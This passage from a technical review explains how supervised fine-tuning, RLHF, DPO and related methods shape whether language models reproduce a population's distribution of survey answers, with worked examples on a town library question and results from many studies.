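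Shares also don't record which residents gave which combinations of answers, so a model cannot learn from soft labels how answers to different questions are related. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports that generating a whole questionnaire in a fixed order captured these relationships better than fine-tuning on single questions, but usually matched each question's shares less accurately.

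### When there are too few answers

In SocSci210, a detailed prompt may describe only one participant. A model that learned to tell every participant apart could reduce its training loss to zero by memorising their answers, and it would then predict each person's answers with certainty. Training works because the model applies what it learns from one participant to similar people. Kolluri and colleagues go through the data only once, which leaves less opportunity for memorising.

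A related weakness of soft labels is sampling error in small groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided World Values Survey respondents in three countries by sex, age and education, and nine of the 72 resulting groups had fewer than ten members. With ten respondents and true shares of 60/30/10, sampling error alone puts the label at an average total variation distance of about 0.15 from the truth, and a model that fits the label perfectly reproduces that error.

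In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) worked out whether limited data make answers too uniform or too varied. They measure the collision probability, the chance that two separate answers to the same prompt agree. For the town it is 0.46. Suppose a model memorises the replies of five random residents. Averaged over many such samples, each answer's share matches the town's, but the collision probability is 0.57, because each sample exaggerates some answers and misses others. With only one resident per sample, it is 1.

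In general, the expected gap between the model's collision probability and the population's is

variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

where bᵢ is the average error in the model's share for answer i over repeated training runs, and the variance is the total variance of its shares between runs. The first two terms are never negative, so they make answers more repetitive. The last can be negative. For a barely trained model that still splits its answers evenly, the terms are about 0, 0.13 and −0.25. Its collision probability is 0.33, so its answers are too varied.

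Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough data, all four came close to the human level on every survey. On programming problems, where they compared program structure, the ratios of model to human collision probability started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

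This is good evidence that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model's answers, although Ziaei found slightly less spread after SFT on World Values Survey data. The researchers also proved that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of KL(p‖q). This bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1. As with a perfect dispersion ratio, a gap of zero doesn't guarantee matching shares.

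When survey answers to a question already exist, reporting their shares is simpler than fine-tuning a language model to predict them. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) compared the two approaches on 20 questions from each of five surveys. The study drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents for training and treated the full survey as the truth. The shares in the training sample had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the truth. Ordinary fine-tuning on soft labels reduced this to 0.121 with Qwen3-4B, but Llama3-8B did slightly worse than the sample, at 0.139. The untrained models had much larger distances (0.81 and 0.95), so comparing against them alone would have overstated the benefit of fine-tuning.

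Their own method adds a second stage that pools information across groups. Suppose the library survey reached 200 mothers and only ten fathers. The method uses all the pairs of groups that differ only in sex to estimate how answers shift between women and men. It then applies this shift to the model's prediction for mothers and trains the prediction for fathers toward the result. The average distance fell to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B and 0.113 for Llama3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the method matched the accuracy of a larger sample with at least 53% less data.

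The second stage assumes that a trait shifts opinions similarly whatever a person's other traits. If having children changes men's views on Sunday opening more than women's, the target for fathers will be wrong. The assumption did little harm in these surveys. The method beat the training sample's shares for at least 94% of groups in every survey, while ordinary fine-tuning did so for 48% to 63%. With large training samples, no method had much room to improve.

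### New questions

The strongest reason to fine-tune on old surveys is to predict answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Jo (2026) tested this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* with a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, training it with soft labels on 70% of the OpinionQA questions and holding out 15% for the final test. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. After training, it was 0.13 on the held-out questions and 0.12 on the training questions, so the model had done much more than memorise the training questions.

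The results from SubPOP are similar. Suh and colleagues estimated that a fresh sample of human respondents would have an error of 0.031 on OpinionQA, which they treated as the noise floor. Fine-tuning reduced Llama-2-7B's error from 0.173 to 0.106, or 47% of the distance to that floor. The error of the much larger Llama-3-70B fell from 0.138 to 0.094. The improvement on the General Social Survey was about as large, which suggests that the models had learned more than patterns specific to one pollster's surveys.

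More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to get from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the noise floor.

The starting model also affects the result, especially on questions unlike those in the training data. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already been through RLHF, put nearly all its probability on one letter and scored 0.308 on OpinionQA. Fine-tuning on survey data brought it to 0.109 on OpinionQA, whose questions resemble the training data, almost level with the version that started from the base model. On the General Social Survey, whose questions are less similar, it reached only 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the version that started from the base model.

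Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 170 of their experiments and tested them on the other 40. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-14B's distance from the human response distribution from 0.205, no better than guessing evenly across the scale, to 0.151. GPT-4o scored 0.174 without fine-tuning, and a resample of the human data scored 0.125. The standard deviation of Llama3-8B's answers after fine-tuning was 0.195, almost the same as the participants' 0.192, while GPT-4o's was 0.154. Both fine-tuned models became slightly less accurate at predicting individuals' answers, as one would expect of models that give less common answers about as often as people do.

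These figures may understate what the models learned, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.6 and only from the most likely answers that together reached 90% of the probability. Under those settings, a model that had perfectly learned a 60/30/10 split between three answers would produce a 76/24/0 split. Much of the measured spread must therefore come from differences between the participants' descriptions.

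Fine-tuning works much better on survey questions the model has already seen in training. When Llama3-8B had trained on the same question under other experimental conditions (for example, after participants had read a different message), its distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, lower than the 0.090 from resampling the human data. When the conditions were familiar but the question was new, the distance fell only from 0.224 to 0.125. Learning how a message shifts opinion appears to be easier than learning the baseline opinion on an unfamiliar question.

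### New groups and topics

SubPOP's training data contain no age groups, yet fine-tuning closed 45% of the gap between Llama-2-7B and the noise floor for age groups, about the same as for the groups in the data. This is a fairly easy test, because people over 65, for example, also belong to the gender, party and income groups that the model trained on, so their answers contributed to the response shares in the training data.

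Suh and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from modeling Americans better in general, regardless of the group in the prompt. They compared the model's answers for one education level with human answers for another. The distance between the answers was larger when the education levels were further apart, much as it is between the human groups. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

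Countries absent from the training data are a harder test, because differences between groups in one population may not hold in another. Huang, Li and Shao trained on World Values Survey data from 46 countries and tested on eight others, all in Africa. In those eight, ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's distance from 0.095 to 0.076 on questions seen in training, and from 0.138 to 0.077 on new questions. Their second stage improved both results, but it helped most with new questions in countries seen in training.

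Training on a few groups can shift errors to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five groups that the Polish model Bielik-11B predicted worst on a question about the importance of God, and trained the model on those groups' answers to other questions. Error fell for all five, by 16.8% on average. But the five groups it predicted worst, which had been American, were now all older Chinese people. They tested only one question, so it is unclear how common this is.

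To test transfer between topics, Jo divided Pew questions into eight subjects, trained on one at a time and tested on the others. Results improved for all but one combination. Training on politics or COVID-19 particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies helped with questions about online dating and social media. Some of this transfer probably reflects real links between opinions. But the untrained model was also poor at the survey format, and training on any subject could fix that. The size of the transfer is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison that separates the two effects.

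### Corrections that leave the model alone

If a model's only fault is overconfidence, raising the temperature could correct it with much less compute than fine-tuning. Jo found that the best single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, which is still clearly worse than fine-tuning's 0.13. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately gave 0.11, but this requires already having the human answers one wants to predict.

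Adjusting the temperature can bring a model's distribution of answers much closer to the town's if the model already ranks the answers in the right order. At temperature 2, the 85/10/5 model answers about 63/22/15, which is close to the town's distribution. Temperature can't change the order, so a model that ranks "never" first will do so at every temperature.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, also leave the model's weights unchanged. They fit a regression that converts the model's share of answers for each option into the human share, then rescale the results to add up to one. They tested this with 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. On a 100-point scale where 100 is a perfect match, the correction raised the score in 95% of settings, by 16.3 points on average. One to ten example distributions were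 often enough.

Most of the gain in the average score was for shares that the researchers had counted from a few sampled answers. When models output percentages directly, the score was already about 80 and rose by only about five points. The correction also improved predictions for the worst-predicted groups but made them somewhat worse for the best-predicted ones. With these percentages, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

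Some of the improvement may also have little to do with the language models. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores from prompts without demographic details are exactly 80.3, across four models. A regression that ignored its input and gave every option an equal share would produce identical scores like these. An even split can beat an overconfident model on average, but it contains no information about respondents' opinions. Kambhatla and colleagues do not report it as a baseline.

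### Open-ended answers and side effects

Survey options are single letters, which makes soft labels easy to apply. Jo also tried a task based on the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). This task is harder because models build many words from several pieces, so "umbrella" may be "um" followed by "brella". Jo arranged the pieces of the valid answers as a tree, calculated the human share at each branch and trained the model to match it. The first piece counted more heavily in the loss because the later pieces depend on it.

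To test the result, Jo generated 100 answers per question and grouped those with similar meanings. The average total variation distance on new questions fell from 0.74 to 0.67, a far smaller improvement than on multiple choice. The share of questions to which the model gave no valid answer fell from about 30% before training to 20% afterwards. Only a tenth of the questions were available for training, which may explain part of why the improvement was smaller.

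Both kinds of training affected unrelated abilities. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on nearly all of 15 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and spread its probability more evenly over the options. Spreading probability this way suits an opinion poll but not an exam, and both label their options with the same letters. After training on *Family Feud*, the model's MMLU scores rose, but it had learned from the game to stop after a few words, so it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

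Jo's model was tiny, and the effect may be smaller in larger models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Suh and colleagues and Skobelev and colleagues both use, also provides a practical safeguard. It freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights, which a developer can load to simulate a survey and remove for everything else.

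## What does preference-based fine-tuning preserve?

Preference-based fine-tuning also trains a model toward a target distribution, but this target combines the reference model's probabilities with rewards inferred from comparisons, rather than being collected from people. Training toward it preserves the odds between two answers only if they earn equal rewards. Otherwise the odds change, usually in favour of the answer that was already ahead, so the model preserves a population's shares of answers only in special cases.

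### From comparisons to rewards

Most methods infer rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that answer a beats answer b with probability

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Only the differences matter, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing.

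Suppose, for now, that comparisons in the library town follow the population shares. Then "every Sunday" beats "some Sundays" 67 times in 100, and "some Sundays" beats "never" 75 times in 100. The rewards that fit are the logarithms of 60, 30 and 10, which are 4.09, 3.40 and 2.30. This is the most favourable case for recovering the town's shares, because they can be computed exactly from the rewards.

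### The distribution that RLHF aims for

RLHF trains the model π to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average of r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The weight β determines whether a model that varies its answers scores better than one that always gives the same answer. Suppose the reference model gives each library answer a third of the time. With β = 1, a model that splits its answers 60/30/10 scores 3.51, while a model that always answers "every Sunday" scores 3.00 because its penalty is much larger. With β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect, and the model that always answers "every Sunday" scores higher, at 3.98 against 3.69.

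At the best possible distribution, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would raise the score. Solving for π gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since the library rewards are logarithms of the shares, exp(r/β) is proportional to each share raised to the power 1/β.

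| Reference model's answers | Optimum at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/33/33 | 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 | 99.9/0.1/0 |
| 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 | 89/11/0 | 99.95/0.05/0 |
| 85/10/5 | 93.6/5.5/0.9 | 97/3/0 | 99.99/0.01/0 |

Only one of these nine settings returns the town's shares, and it requires a reference model that gives each answer about the library equal probability. Starting from that model, RLHF has the same effect as sampling the town's distribution at temperature β. If the reference model already matches the town, β = 1 gives 78/20/2, because popularity counts twice, through the reference model and the reward. A developer who fits a model to survey data and then applies RLHF with these rewards will undo some of the match.

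*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), so RLHF is already a way of matching a distribution. The paper also shows that a suitable reward can make a chosen distribution the optimum. Moving a model from 85/10/5 to 60/30/10 at β = 1 would require rewards of −0.35, 1.10 and 0.69. "Every Sunday" gets the lowest reward because the reference model overuses it. Asking residents which answer they prefer would not produce rewards like these.

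The optimum does preserve some things. The odds between two answers are

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β),

so answers with equal rewards keep their old odds at any β. If a reward model scores "every Sunday" and "some Sundays" equally and "never" far lower, a 60/30/10 model moves toward 67/33/0. The two-to-one ratio survives, and the 10% view disappears.

Preference-based fine-tuning can also preserve the ranking of the answers if the rewards rank them correctly and β is small enough for the rewards to outweigh the reference model. With a reference model at 10/10/80, "every Sunday" overtakes "never" only when β is below 0.86. A small β therefore makes it more likely that the most popular answer comes first, but it also reduces the other answers' shares.

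### DPO aims for the same distribution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach this optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum expresses the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, this leaves the DPO loss:

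−ln σ( β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

Training directly on comparisons produces the same sharpening. If "every Sunday" is preferred to "some Sundays" two to one, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when 0.1 times the natural log of the model's odds equals ln 2. This requires odds of 1,024 to 1, the same as in the RLHF optimum.

This equivalence assumes enough comparisons to show the true win rates. Real data sets often contain only one comparison of a given pair of responses, so the winner has a recorded win rate of 100%. The loss then keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses grows.

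The loss also depends only on the gap between the two compared answers. Suppose training a model to prefer "every Sunday" to "some Sundays" moves its probabilities from 60% "every Sunday", 30% "some Sundays" and 10% "never" to 20%, 5% and 75%. The loss has fallen because the odds between the compared answers have risen from 2 to 4, but the preferred answer is a third as likely as before and "never" now has most of the probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

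*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model, was trained on 100 comparisons for 1,000 passes. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437. The gap grew from 12 to 129, as the loss requires, but both kinds of response became far less likely. Nobody would normally train for this long on so little data, but the average for the preferred responses had already fallen to −281 after 100 passes.

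Razin and colleagues found displacement in a much simpler setting. They trained three models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of that loss was harmless because variants such as "yes" became more likely. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

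One explanation relies on the fact that a model represents each word as a list of numbers. A DPO update pushes the model in the direction found by subtracting the rejected word's numbers from the preferred word's. When the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels out, including much of what made the preferred word likely. The remaining direction may point toward an unrelated word or one with the opposite meaning.

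The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used direct preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the comparisons were between two refusals, so making one less likely also made the other less likely. Removing the comparisons whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

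A mathematical result in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why DPO can make even the preferred responses in its training data less likely. The DPO loss also corresponds to a second objective, which penalises movement away from the reference model only on responses in the data. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best solution to that objective cuts the probability of every response in the data to at most 37% of its original value. The paper proposes a loss that removes this incentive and performed about as well as DPO in the paper's tests.

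Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several candidates, including the initial SFT model, limited model capacity and the interaction of many training examples. The single-prompt results show that displacement doesn't require many examples, and Razin and colleagues also found it in models without SFT. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in the small model Pythia-410M, probability moved from both compared responses to outputs that were already highly probable, which is directly relevant to variety.

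RLHF with a separate reward model has a partial safeguard, because the reward model scores answers that the current model writes. If "never" became a common answer, the reward model would score it. DPO on a fixed data set may never test the answers that gain probability, so its result can be further from the population distribution than the theoretical optimum it shares with RLHF.

### Preference collapse and a penalty that avoids it

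If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model that maximises average reward with no penalty will always give the first. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that the usual KL penalty doesn't ensure that the model preserves this split, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. For two answers, when the penalty's weight β is 1, the trained model's odds are the reward model's odds multiplied by the reference model's.

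The fine-tuned model can therefore favour the reference model's preferred answer even when most of the people who made the comparisons preferred another. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer b, but the reference model favours answer a by 99 to 1. The optimal fine-tuned model still gives a 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically vanishes, preference collapse. Replacing KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family leaves the reference model's bias in place, and stopping training early only reduces it.

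In open-ended text, reference models often assign very different probabilities to two responses. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. Length is a likely reason. Each added word lowers a response's probability, so a long answer can be thousands of times less likely than a short one for reasons mostly unrelated to its content.

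Their remedy starts from the result they want, which is a model whose probabilities are proportional to e^r. They call this preference matching. They then ask which penalty would make it the optimum. Let R(π) be an unknown term added to the reward of an answer with probability π. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. Preference matching requires r to equal ln π plus a constant, so R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −ln π plus a constant. Solving this equation gives

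R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π,

where the two constants don't affect the optimum. The useful part is −ln π, whose average is the entropy of the model's answers. The objective becomes average reward plus entropy, with a fixed weight of 1 and no reference model. With the library rewards, it returns 60/30/10 from any starting point.

The entropy term failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF, and its sentences did not read naturally. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible responses may not score the meaningless ones low enough to make up for how many there are. They therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere.

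They tested this conditional version on a large public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For pairs of responses, they measured the KL divergence from the language model's relative probabilities to the reward model's, which would be zero if the two matched exactly. It fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68), so both models matched the reward model clearly better, but still imperfectly.

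In the improved Llama-2-7B run, which scored 1.57, average response length also rose from 108 to 254, and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Output entropy, which the method is meant to encourage, was lower than under ordinary RLHF (0.79 compared with 1.05). The results are therefore better evidence of closer agreement with the reward model than of greater variety. The experiment included no human survey, so it didn't test whether the model matched a population.

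Preference matching is also the wrong aim for many prompts, and Xiao and colleagues restrict it to questions without a single correct answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but shouldn't assert it in half its answers on the topic.

### When the target has already collapsed

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings the optimum itself has little variety, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. People often attribute lost variety to failures of training instead, such as too little exploration or a poor optimiser. The paper identifies two causes of this narrow optimum, both of which follow from the odds formula.

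The first is a small β. When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e^100 (about 10^43) times more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this β as commonly used. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. β is therefore of little use for predicting how narrow a model will become unless the size of the reward differences is also known.

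*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a minimum for the top answer's share from its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is Δ and the reference model gives the top answer probability q, that answer's final share is at least q/(q + (1 − q)e^(−Δ/β)). For the library with an even reference and β = 0.1, the minimum is 99.8% and the exact share is 99.9%.

The second cause is equal rewards combined with an uneven reference model. In mathematics, a program can often check an answer and award 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the reference model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, the optimum has the same imbalance. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio between the two methods. Preserving this ratio would help if the reference model already matched a population, but here it preserves a lack of variety.

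Some papers take the opposite view of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say it prevents collapse to single high-reward answers, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that every answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps nonzero probability at the optimum, but this guarantee is weak. If the reference model gives the answers equal probability and β = 0.1, "never" keeps a probability of about one in 60 million, so a survey of a thousand simulated residents would almost certainly contain no "never" answers.

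GX-Chen and colleagues' fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the method picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the new reward

R(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

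A good answer gets a larger bonus the less likely the reference model was to produce it, which exactly cancels that model's bias. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for outputting 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often.

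Training itself must cause some of the narrowing here, beyond what the collapsed target explains, perhaps through chance early in a run. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds between 1 and 2, so a run that settles on 2 has moved away from that optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove.

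The results on open-ended chat were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. Two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60, against 1.28 for the ordinary method that MARA modifies. They also produced more distinct answers per prompt (4.14 and 4.62, against 3.88). But their embedding-based diversity was 0.186 and 0.193, about the same as the ordinary method's 0.192 and below the model's 0.220 before this training.

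If all three library answers count as good, MARA's target is an even split, which gives the 10% view a third of the answers. That suits a developer who wants several good story ideas or candidate drug molecules, the other use that GX-Chen and colleagues tested. MARA isn't designed to match a population, so a pollster would need bonuses calculated from survey shares.

### Why the direction of KL divergence doesn't explain collapse

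A common explanation for collapse is that RLHF minimises reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖target), while SFT minimises forward KL divergence, KL(target‖π). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, forward KL encourages "mode covering" because it penalises a model for missing any part of the target. Reverse KL is "mode seeking" because a model can do fairly well by concentrating on one part of the target and ignoring the rest.

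GX-Chen and colleagues show that this contrast depends on the model being unable to match the target. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both. A language model, however, can represent any split among three library answers. Both divergences are then zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so perfect training with either one reaches the target. If the target is 99.9/0.1/0, training with forward KL will also lead to 99.9/0.1/0.

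Replacing the reverse KL penalty in RLHF with a forward one, KL(π_ref‖π), changes the target, so it differs from minimising forward KL to the old target. In the new target, each answer's probability is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the library with an even reference and β = 0.1, this gives about 93.6/4.6/1.8. The minority answers get more probability than under the reverse penalty, but the result is still far from 60/30/10, and it becomes narrower as β falls.

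The direction can matter when a model can't represent its target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case for an ideal distribution that would drop every invalid answer and leave the odds between valid ones unchanged. It predicts qualitatively that, as β shrinks, the best distribution the model can represent may put almost all its probability on a few valid answers. This is another way for a model to collapse, which the library example can't show because it has only three answers.

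### What the reward means when raters disagree

All the library calculations so far assumed comparisons that follow the population shares. Real raters judge by their own opinions, and developers usually pool the results without recording who made each judgment. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

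A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The result assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

In the library town, "every Sunday" beats "some Sundays" by 60 to 40, and "some Sundays" beats "never" by 90 to 10. If the residents who want some Sundays split evenly between the other two answers, "every Sunday" wins 67.5% of its comparisons on average, "some Sundays" 65% and "never" 17.5%. With the rewards that fit these results, an even reference and β = 1, the optimum is about 47% "every Sunday", 43% "some Sundays" and 10% "never". An even reference with β = 1 was the only setting that recovered the town's shares exactly, but it no longer does, because "some Sundays" gains from being nobody's last choice.

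Now suppose that everyone whose first choice is "some Sundays" would rather have none than all of them. "Some Sundays" still wins 65% of its comparisons, but "every Sunday" now wins only 60%. The reward model scores "some Sundays" highest, although 60% of residents prefer "every Sunday" to it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give this compromise 81% of the time, nearly triple its previous share, and suppress the majority view. Preference-based fine-tuning therefore doesn't always amplify the most popular answer.

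This voting rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the residents who want every Sunday claimed to prefer "never" to "some Sundays", the average win rate of "some Sundays" would fall to 35%, and "every Sunday" would come first.

Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students, mostly from high-income families, on university admissions. Most raters prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Mentioning the grant may still do more good on average, since it matters enormously to a few students and mildly inconveniences the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

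One proposal is that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In a test, comparisons from raters who judged helpfulness were pooled with comparisons from raters who judged harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but 0.53 in the combined data. The method thus detected the disagreement without any information about its cause.

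A developer can use the range to avoid answers that some raters would score very badly. On prompts written to elicit harmful replies, this reduced how often one version of the reward model ranked a harmful reply above a safe one from 32% to 13%. On an opinion question, the same method would work against distributional alignment, because it lowers the score of any answer that a minority strongly dislikes.

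### Raters' taste for familiar text

Equal rewards would preserve the reference model's odds, but raters may not reward equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. They use a base model's probability as the measure of how typical a text is.

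To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

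Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If all three library answers are equally useful and the reference model splits 60/30/10 between them, the optimum without the bias is also 60/30/10. With α = 0.57, it is about 72/24/4 at β = 1 and 99/1/0 at β = 0.1. A mild preference for typical answers can therefore move almost all the probability to one of several equally good answers. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per word, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

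The evidence that raters prefer more typical text is fairly strong, but the reason is less certain. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. Part of α could then reflect real quality, which a developer would want to reward. The effect on variety would be the same either way, and Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues respond by changing the prompt to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities.

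## What does holding a model close to its starting point preserve?

Limiting how far training can move a model preserves the reference model's distribution of answers. This preserves a population's distribution only if the reference model already matches that population. Suppose the reference model answers the library question 90/8/2 and the town's shares are 60/30/10. The total variation distance between the two is 0.30. An infinitely strong KL penalty prevents any change to the model, so the distance stays at 0.30.

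Weakening the penalty moves the model further from the town's shares if the rewards favour popular answers. The table gives this distance after perfect training, with each answer's reward equal to the logarithm of its share.

| β | Reference model at 90/8/2 | Reference model at 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A strong penalty is therefore useful once a developer has fitted the model to survey data. With β = 10, RLHF moves a model that matches the survey only to about 62/29/9. With the other reference model, which does not match the survey, the same penalty preserves the mismatch.

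Different rewards could move the 90/8/2 model closer to the town's shares, but the limit may prevent a perfect match. The KL divergence from the town's shares to 90/8/2 is 0.31 nats, so any limit below that rules out a perfect match whatever the rewards are. The limit may also preserve a mismatch that nobody wants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that internet text contains harmful biases about demographic groups, and that these can persist through RLHF.

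### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that RLHF with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference. Bayesian updating multiplies each possibility's prior probability by a weight for how well that possibility fits new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. The RLHF optimum has the same form, with the reference model's probabilities as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight. With an infinite β, the evidence has no effect and the prior stays the same. With β = 1 and the rewards in the table, a prior of 90/8/2 becomes about 95/4/0.4.

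On this reading, the penalty helps keep training stable and also changes the goal from a single highest-scoring answer to a distribution. It separates choosing a target distribution from training a model to reach it, so a developer who dislikes the target can change it.

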